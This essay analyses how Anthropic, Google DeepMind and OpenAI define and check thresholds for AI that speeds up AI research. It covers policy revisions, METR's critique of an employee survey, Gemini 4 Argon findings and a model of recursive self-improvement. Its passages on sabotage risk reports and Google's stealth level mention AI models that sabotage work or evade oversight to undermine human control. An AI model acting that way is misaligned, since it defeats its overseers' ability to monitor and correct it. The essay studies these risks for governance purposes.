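At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers. It also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic needed at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights.

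At first Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model fell short of an easier checkpoint, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This stopped working as models improved. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so Anthropic needed other evidence that the model was below the threshold.

### Three baselines in five months

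On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated research. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic added that earlier thresholds that were easier to measure might be sensible. One of the levels it had just removed, AI R&D-4, was an earlier threshold but had not proved easy to measure.

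The new wording was ambiguous, because "progress" could mean either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant capabilities. It gave two ways to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
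- AI capabilities improve at double the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause.

A footnote gives the example of effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year. Double the pace would be 81-fold growth.

Anthropic announced version 3.1 as a minor update that did not significantly change the substance of the policy. But the policy's changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold, including a change to the baseline. Version 3.0 seemed to use the pace of progress before April 2024 as the baseline. Double that pace would be 16 points a year on Epoch's capability index. Models were already improving almost that fast, probably without much help from AI. Comparing progress with the pace people would achieve without AI avoids this false alarm, but nobody can observe that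 pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the baseline again on 8 July. The pace must also be double the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. The continuing trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose capabilities improved by an average of 8 points a year between 2018 and 2024, and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help was 15 points a year. Suppose also that good ideas have since become harder to find, so people working without AI would now manage only 10.

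| Version | Baseline | Pace needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | The 2018 to 2024 average (8 points a year) | 16 points a year |
| 3.1 | The pace expected now without AI (10) | 20 |
| 3.4 | The higher of that pace and the fastest extended pace without much AI help (15) | 30 |

If AI raised the pace to 22 points a year, the lab would have crossed the threshold under versions 3.0 and 3.1 but not under version 3.4.

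Anthropic made the July change with such a case in mind, where progress could be steady or even slowing, yet still much faster than it would be without AI. The company argues that there could then be strong reasons to expect the trend to continue, since whatever is slowing research would keep offsetting AI's help. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define.

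This is a reasonable way to detect an explosion in capabilities, but a worse way to detect a model's large contribution to its successor. If a lab's models kept improving steadily only because AI did most of the research, the lab would stay below the threshold indefinitely. Its progress could also accelerate suddenly if human research stopped slowing down, for instance because a new method opened up many easy improvements.

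### What happens if a model crosses the threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in the policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards weren't ready before the next capability level. As an exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

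Under the old policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A model now counts as having crossed a threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has, so doubt no longer automatically leads to stronger safeguards. This change matters more as the evidence gets harder to interpret.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had been slow to regulate. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest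 protections would set the pace.

Crossing the threshold now makes a model "highly capable" in the policy's terms. Anthropic has three firm commitments for such models:

- If its published Risk Report on the model omits so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusion, an independent reviewer must get a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly.
- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
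- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.

Neither rule about delay covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic could continue in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing even where the rules don't require it. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

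Anthropic's other plans for this level include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and regular tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies. The company intends to carry these out whatever others do, and by April it had launched the security projects. It recommends much stricter measures for the industry as a whole, such as controls that even a company's chief executive can't easily get around, but it doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

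### Claude Opus 4.6 and sixteen employees

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report contained much of what would have gone into the affirmative case had the model reached the threshold.

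Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed Opus 4.6 under the new policy. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some internal ones. The February report rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged that Opus 4.6 was still "far from" being able to do all the work required for research in the most important fields.

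Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research were saturated by then, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

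The survey was about a threshold that Anthropic was dropping, but its results were still relevant to the new one, because a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace the entire research staff. Such a model could still speed up research a great deal, though, which the survey didn't cover.

### METR's review

METR began an official review of this part of the Risk Report in March 2026 and published it in May. The policy didn't require a review, because Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but Anthropic was testing the process. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an account of the follow-up conversations and some results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

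METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the risk report's evidence inadequate to show this. Without outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR's most basic criticism of the survey was that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, all 16 would have chosen that option. Anthropic could then have reported a unanimous result even though its staff thought the model had a substantial chance of meeting the threshold. Showing that the risk is very low requires much lower probabilities, so METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter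 any percentage.

The follow-up could also push the result in only one direction, because it contacted only people with high answers. If some people misread the question and rated the model too high while others misread it and rated it too low, the follow-up would correct only the high ratings. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only summaries of the conversations and treated this as a minor issue.

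One of the five never directly said the chance was below 50 percent. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them with the rest. METR considered this a significant problem. An accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and that one didn't answer the question.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included the safety level that a positive finding would trigger, and respondents read in the opening lines that the survey was one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Regardless of the wording, METR doubted that people could answer accurately, because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. It was especially sceptical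 that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge how good it might become with better tools.

METR's most important objection would hold even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. But progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to show that the risk was low, even though it agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research.

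This objection doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was speeding up research dangerously. Under the formula and weights used earlier, researchers would have to be roughly 10 times as productive to double the pace of progress through better algorithms alone if people and chips substitute well for each other, and about 21 times as productive if they substitute moderately well. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have raised productivity that much, but Anthropic should have made that argument in the report.

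Anthropic also treated automated AI research as an early warning of automated research in other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally backed by comparisons of how well AI performs in each field.

METR accepted the overall conclusion mainly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That record is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a lab has to make this kind of decision before releasing a model, when no such record exists. Public reports also reveal little about how much a model speeds up research inside a lab.

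A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information from the review, and Anthropic could also have vetoed publication altogether. It made no redactions, and the published criticism was severe, so there is no sign that it used these powers to protect itself. METR wants companies to have no general veto over future reviews.

### What Anthropic changed in response

METR wrote one review of the original Risk Report and another that took into account two edits it expected from Anthropic. Anthropic was to clarify that one respondent had never directly answered the key question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffold improvements in that question, because leaving the word out slightly overstated the survey's result. METR dropped two criticisms from the updated review because of these edits. It kept its overall verdict and its criticisms of the answer options,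 the follow-up and the missing discussion of acceleration.

Anthropic made larger changes in the same period, though it hasn't publicly credited METR with them. METR sent a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March. Eight days later, version 3.1 clarified how much acceleration would cross the threshold. Anthropic said it made this change because readers had noticed ambiguities. On 29 April, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees aspects of its governance, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

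The trust did not use this power for the next report, which Anthropic published in August. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust should use it next time at the latest. He also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report without changing its conclusions.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was a harder case than Opus 4.6. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the system card, the model exceeded the best human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's suite, but the suite was saturated. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees, only two more than for Opus 4.6.

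Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The capability trend had turned sharply upwards, and staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. The finding therefore relied on Anthropic's arguments that the jump in capabilities came from advances by human researchers, and that a fourfold gain in productivity is far too small to double the pace of progress. The productivity argument is sound, since a doubling probably takes at least a tenfold gain, but outsiders can't check the claim about human advances.

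For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic relied less on staff opinion. It recorded where the model fell short of human researchers across 886 uses before release, which gives much more detail than staff opinions do. Readers can also judge whether specific failures are serious and whether the next model still has them. The other main evidence was the capability trend. Mythos 5 improved on its predecessors about as much as Mythos Preview had, with no sign that the improvements were getting larger. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration.

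Equal jumps are reassuring only if the time between models stays the same. If each model scores eight points higher than the last, but the lab releases one every three months instead of every six, its models improve twice as fast.

The August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models and activities up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company's capability scores were growing faster than linearly, but at less than twice the pace from before AI began to help. Anthropic was now discussing acceleration short of full automation, which METR had found missing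 from the February report.

Anthropic had again become noticeably less confident in its rating for automated research, partly because the best task-based tests were saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blog says the rating stayed at "low", but it was "very low" in February, so it seems to have risen by a step. Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

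The article also describes Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos models and that the company did not plan to release. A lab can use a model for research without releasing it, so an unreleased model can contribute as much to its successor as a public one. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose much greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic must also cover in its Risk Reports any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

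Anthropic has not found that Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 crossed the threshold either. In September 2026, the month it released Opus 5.5, it again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. By then the capability trend was the main evidence, and at least one published estimate based on the Opus 5.5 card put the pace at 1.5 or more times the earlier pace. The automation index, which Anthropic also introduced that September, could have supplied further evidence, but the threshold doesn't depend on how much of the work AI leads.

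A trend in capability scores shows AI's help only after a delay, perhaps eight months for released models. The policy partly allows for this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Anthropic could act on what researchers report about an internal model before the scores reflect the change. But the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be to count as expected, so a company under pressure to release a model could keep waiting for clearer data.

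### How close METR's October estimate comes

Anthropic's threshold compares its current pace with what the pace would be now without AI. In its October assessment, METR put Anthropic's recent pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, nearly a doubling, but attributed only about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, so the increase that counts toward the threshold is smaller.

By METR's figures, Anthropic's models gained 29 points a year, about 11 of them because of AI. Without AI they would have gained about 18, so AI made progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

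The same calculation shows how fast models would have to improve to cross this part of the threshold. Let r be the measured acceleration and a the share of it due to AI. Without AI, progress would be 1 + (1 − a)(r − 1) times as fast as in the earlier period, so AI has doubled the pace when

r = 2 × (1 + (1 − a)(r − 1)).

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration (a = 0.8), r must reach about 2.7, close to the top of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused all of it, an r of 2.0 would be enough. If AI caused half or less, no value of r would be high enough, because progress without AI would always be more than half as fast as progress with it.

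So the finding depends as much on the share due to AI as on the slope of the trend, and METR calls its 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain. An error in the other baseline could also matter, and METR suspects that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's models had once gained 18 points a year over three generations without much AI help, the pace would have to reach 36 points a year to double.

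On METR's central figures, Anthropic was still below its threshold. On this baseline, Anthropic would exceed the threshold if the measured pace rose to 2.3 times the old pace and AI caused 95 percent of the acceleration. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

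## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the three thresholds compared

Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, but it doesn't put a number on the speed-up. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out in April, is built around Critical Capability Levels. These are thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Two of them concern machine-learning research:

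- Acceleration: the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and as a result AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- Automation: the model can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that aims to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

Version 3.1 still seems to be the latest. It was the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page in late July, and the company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model uses a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

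Google uses a scale developed by RAND to recommend how well a company should protect the model's weights at each level. For the acceleration level, it recommends Security Level 3, which may include controls that stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own. For the automation level, it recommends Security Level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

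Google recommends less security for the acceleration level because it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, which a thief with only the weights would lack. A model that can replace a research team is more dangerous if stolen, since anyone with enough chips could use it to reach much stronger capabilities quickly. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if the protection matches what other companies give to similar models.

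The word "any" in the automation level is ambiguous. Suppose AI could fully replace one small team that tunes kernels, but no other team. The model has reached the level if "any" means "at least one", but is far from it if "any" means "whichever team you pick". Google's reason for recommending Security Level 4 fits the second meaning better, because nobody could reach much stronger capabilities quickly by automating kernel tuning alone. The second meaning is also close to Anthropic's test of replacing all its research staff, though Anthropic allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people.

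### Alert thresholds and safety cases

Google tests models for signs that they are approaching a level. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but the framework contains no value for either research level, so outsiders can't tell from it how far a threshold has moved.

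Once a model reaches one of the two research levels, Google has to write a safety case, which explains why the remaining risk is acceptable so that others can assess the argument. Google's governance body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Google doesn't need a safety case to continue developing the model, whereas OpenAI has to halt development at its Critical level. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google extended safety cases to large internal deployments because these can be risky too.

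Google gives automating machine-learning research as an example of high-risk internal use. But use is hard to separate from development when a model helps make its successor. Suppose Gemini agents run 500 experiments, and researchers use the results to choose training data for the next Gemini. Running the experiments probably requires a safety case. Training the next model on the chosen data is further development, which doesn't require one, even though the agents' work affects the successor through that step.

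### An effect that Google has to observe first

No test can show that a new model has reached the acceleration level, because the level requires that someone has used the model and that progress has sped up as a result. This makes the safety-case rule partly circular. Google must approve a safety case before any high-risk internal use of a model at this level, but a model is likely to reach the level only through such use.

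A model's help takes time to show up in capability scores, which adds to the problem. By the time an acceleration is visible, Google's researchers will probably have moved on to a newer model that hasn't accelerated anything yet.

An alert threshold could give an earlier warning, since Google can base it on expert opinion as well as test results. For instance, Google could start a closer study as soon as staff report that a new model has doubled their output. Google commits to a full assessment before a frontier model's first release outside the company, but it sets no deadline for assessing a model that only its own staff use.

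The level's definition gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical rates". A lab whose models gain 16 points a year on Epoch's capability index is improving them twice as fast as the rate before April 2024, but only slightly faster than the rate since then.

Google gives a reason for relying on its own record of progress as well as on tests. When it assesses whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to allow for outsiders who may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help. In AI research, it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so if Gemini could greatly speed up that research, Google's own researchers should be among the first to notice.

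This is a good argument for looking at real use, especially since research tests have become easier for models and their scores often don't carry over to a lab's own work. But other companies may use models more skilfully, even if they don't try harder. Google expects acceleration to depend on workflows, so a lack of acceleration could mean that Gemini isn't capable enough or that Google hasn't yet learned to use it well. If Google hasn't learned to use it well, a better-organised company with the same model might already be speeding up.

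### What Google found for Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research as one of four areas of severe risk. Google has used the research-engineering benchmark RE-Bench in its safety decisions. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, it also assessed how far AI had automated research inside the company.

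Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives two findings from this assessment. There was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and some parts of research were becoming automated while people remained involved. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes the evidence:

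- Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists.
- AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code.
- The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. A person still reviewed every change before release.
- Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.
- An index of Gemini's progress, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant.

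Google rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now. People were still needed to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

The two code figures are far apart because an agent can write most of a change that a person planned and corrected. Such a change counts towards the 75 percent but not towards the 11.9 percent. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish account of the same report, describes the remaining 88 percent or so of changes as needing human direction or a direct human contribution. The delegated share is probably more informative about research, and it grew by more than half in five months from a low base.

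The survey covered only twelve people, fewer than the Anthropic survey of 16 that METR criticised. Senior staff can see whether faster coding leads to faster projects, but they may know less than junior researchers about what agents do each day, and they have a stake in the answer.

The index is better evidence, but it covers only about six months after the break. It then grew 1.3 times as fast as before, which is about the acceleration calculated earlier for researchers who work four times as fast, if people and chips can substitute for each other moderately well. If Google's index is about as noisy as the capability scores considered earlier, a doubling of the rate of progress would typically have produced a ratio of at least 1.4 after six months. The result is therefore some evidence against a doubling, but it can't rule out that AI had begun to speed up Google's progress by a third.

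Argon scored above the trend line. Google attributed this to more investment and computing power, much as Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump to human research. Google's explanation should be easier to check, because an outsider with the company's compute figures could calculate how large a gain to expect.

Google was more worried about three other thresholds than about the research levels. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google couldn't rule out that the unmitigated model was approaching all three. Two concern cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones. The third, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is one of the new Tracked Capability Levels, which Google uses for risks that are significant but less than severe. A model at this level might understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control.

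The stealth level also matters for research, because an agent that writes training code has unusual opportunities to do harm unnoticed. A model that reaches this level needs regular risk assessments covering high-risk internal use, even if it hasn't accelerated research. Google could therefore have to review Argon's work on the next Gemini without finding that Argon had reached either research level.

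### What Google's leaders say

Google's leaders have described AI's contribution in much stronger terms. In a video Google published in October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement had driven the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

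Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* gives a more cautious account of the same interview. Kavukcuoglu didn't explain how Google uses self-improvement, and he attributed much of the gain to investments and choices the company had made six or seven months earlier. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it has several other ways to improve its models.

These statements may be compatible with the October finding, because Gemini models could be doing a lot of useful work without making overall progress much faster. Google had also released three more Gemini 4 models by the time of the interview, so Kavukcuoglu was talking about more than Argon. A leader who wants customers and investors to value the new models also has reason to emphasise self-improvement.

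But taken at face value, Kavukcuoglu's claim comes close to the definition of the acceleration level. If AI's help is driving a leap in capabilities, then Google has used a model to accelerate AI development, and the only remaining question is whether the acceleration is substantial. If the threshold were numerical, Google could publish a figure showing whether the model Kavukcuoglu described had reached it.

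### The three thresholds side by side

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. The shared elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and deployment safeguards. But the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set for acceleration differ in almost every detail. The table uses OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical, the acceleration test in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and Google's acceleration level.

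| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Time needed for a generational model improvement | Pace at which AI capabilities improve | Pace of AI progress, undefined |
| Baseline period | 2024 | Now, without significant AI help, or the fastest pace over at least three generations without it, whichever is higher | "Historical rates", no dates |
| Size of the trigger | Fivefold | Twofold | "Substantially", no number |
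| Duration | Several months | No fixed period, but the trend must seem likely to bring greater acceleration | None stated |
| Evidence used so far | Five automated research tests | Capability trend, staff reports and records of the model's failures | Staff survey, code records, index of 92 tests and research tests |
| Consequence | Halt development until Critical safeguards are specified | Outside review if the Risk Report omits too much; delay only in some competitive situations | Security Level 3 recommended; safety case before release or high-risk internal use; development can continue |
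| Outside check | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Required in some cases; METR has reviewed the evidence | As needed, with no fixed trigger |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds can also be met without an observed acceleration. A superhuman research agent would meet OpenAI's, and models that could replace Anthropic's research staff would meet Anthropic's. Google's automation level has a similar purpose.

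Suppose a lab's models gained 15 points a year on a capability index in 2024 and 2025, then sustained a rate of 45 points a year for a full year. Training compute grew no faster than before, and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration.

Under OpenAI's rule, a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes just under seven. The lagging indicator requires a drop to four weeks, so the lab could continue at this pace for years without triggering it, and only the leading indicator could lead to a halt. The model would very probably be rated High, which requires security that OpenAI's recent models already need for other reasons.

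Anthropic would compare the new pace with the pace expected without AI. Of the 30 extra points, AI added 24, so people alone would now achieve 21 points a year. The lab's 45 points are more than double that, which would be 42. If the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, the model crosses the threshold. If AI were responsible for only 70 percent of the acceleration, people alone would achieve 24 points, and the same threefold acceleration would fall short of the required 48.

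Even after a positive finding, Anthropic wouldn't necessarily slow down, because its rules on delay don't cover a close race with a careless competitor.

Google would have to decide whether a threefold acceleration was substantial, and it would be hard to argue that it wasn't. The lower estimate of AI's share wouldn't matter much, because Google doesn't specify how much of the acceleration must come from AI. If Google decided the acceleration was substantial, it would need a safety case to release the model or keep using it for high-risk research, but it could keep developing both the model and its successor.

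So the company with the vaguest threshold might be the first to find that a model has met it, while OpenAI, whose threshold has the strictest automatic consequence, might not find that any model has met its own.

### Who outside the companies can check

Outsiders can estimate roughly how fast a company's released models have improved, though only after a delay. They can't see unreleased models, the compute used for each model, or the records of what AI contributed. Those records matter most for judging whether Anthropic's or Google's threshold has been met, because both require AI to have helped cause the acceleration.

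Google offers the least outside scrutiny on this question. Its Argon report has sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for manipulation, but none for machine-learning research. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher writing as frontierrisk criticises Google for not saying when it will involve outside experts or what information they will get. The framework also doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

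Google aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This leaves Google to judge whether the model has reached that level and whether its safeguards are good enough. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Officials can use such access to test what Argon can do, but they would need Google's research records to find out how much it had sped up the company's work.

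In September, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord. *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* (Hindustan Times) reports that they pledged stronger internal controls and monitoring. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord also covers an external auditor. An auditor could usefully check whether a company follows its own procedures, but Google could pass that check without defining "substantially".

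A more direct check would be to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. The same month, the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match the commitment.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal records, is the closest published example of what such evaluators could do. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, and Anthropic was responding to the result by early November, so METR must have started in August, before Amodei's September promise. The assessment is therefore evidence that outside access can work, but not that the promise led to it.

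It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has since let evaluators work inside the company long-term. To check the thresholds, evaluators would need to see new models before release, follow compute spending over time and question researchers without managers choosing whom they meet. They would also need the right to publish their main estimates. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is the part that matters most for Anthropic's threshold.

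## Is AI development becoming self-reinforcing?

A lab could meet the acceleration tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even if much of its speed came from adding staff and chips. Its acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because the lab would slow down again if it stopped adding them.

Debates about this often mix up three claims:

- AI helps AI research.
- The help grows with each new model.
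- The help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing.

There is strong evidence that AI helps with AI development. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, mainly in the role of an assistant. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. The Indian Express reports that METR saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

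The help also seems to be growing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the coding uplift reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. The gain over working without AI rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of this increase came from Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in capability, and after correcting for that, the group estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months. Employees probably overestimate the gain, but that wouldn't change the trend much unless they overestimate it more each time.

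It is much less clear that the loop can sustain acceleration by itself, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a lab's models a few points ahead of where they would otherwise be. The better models speed up the lab's research, but the lab has also used up one of the easier ideas, which slows it down. This lead grows if the speed-up is the larger effect and shrinks if it isn't.

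Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a reproduction number, much like the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads. Small gains amplify themselves when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition from three quantities that a lab could try to measure:

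- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency ends up higher if research effort is permanently 1 percent higher. Research effort combines people, AI labour and experiment compute in one number. The return is low if ideas quickly become harder to find.
- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when the lab's model gains one point on the Epoch index.
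- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is the number of points a model gains when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. (The odd factor is the base of natural logarithms, which keeps the formula simple.)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of effort × response of capability > 1.

The last quantity is the easiest to estimate, at about 6.5 points if better methods count for as much as more training compute. The return to research is harder to observe, but when algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. On that assumption, labs have had to triple their research effort each time they tripled their efficiency.

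With these values, the condition becomes 1 × (response of effort) × 6.5 > 1, so one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. At that threshold, a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1 percent, which eventually produces another 1 percent gain.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to Opus 4.8 made research 15 percent more productive. Nobody has measured the effect of that switch, so Cunningham and colleagues instead use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point.

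The strength of the loop is the product of the three quantities, 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. Since 9 percent is less than 15, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough.

### What a weaker loop can do

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Let q be the strength of the loop and g₀ the pace of progress without AI's help, with staff and chips growing steadily. AI adds q times the actual pace g, so g = g₀ + q × g, which gives

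g = g₀ / (1 − q).

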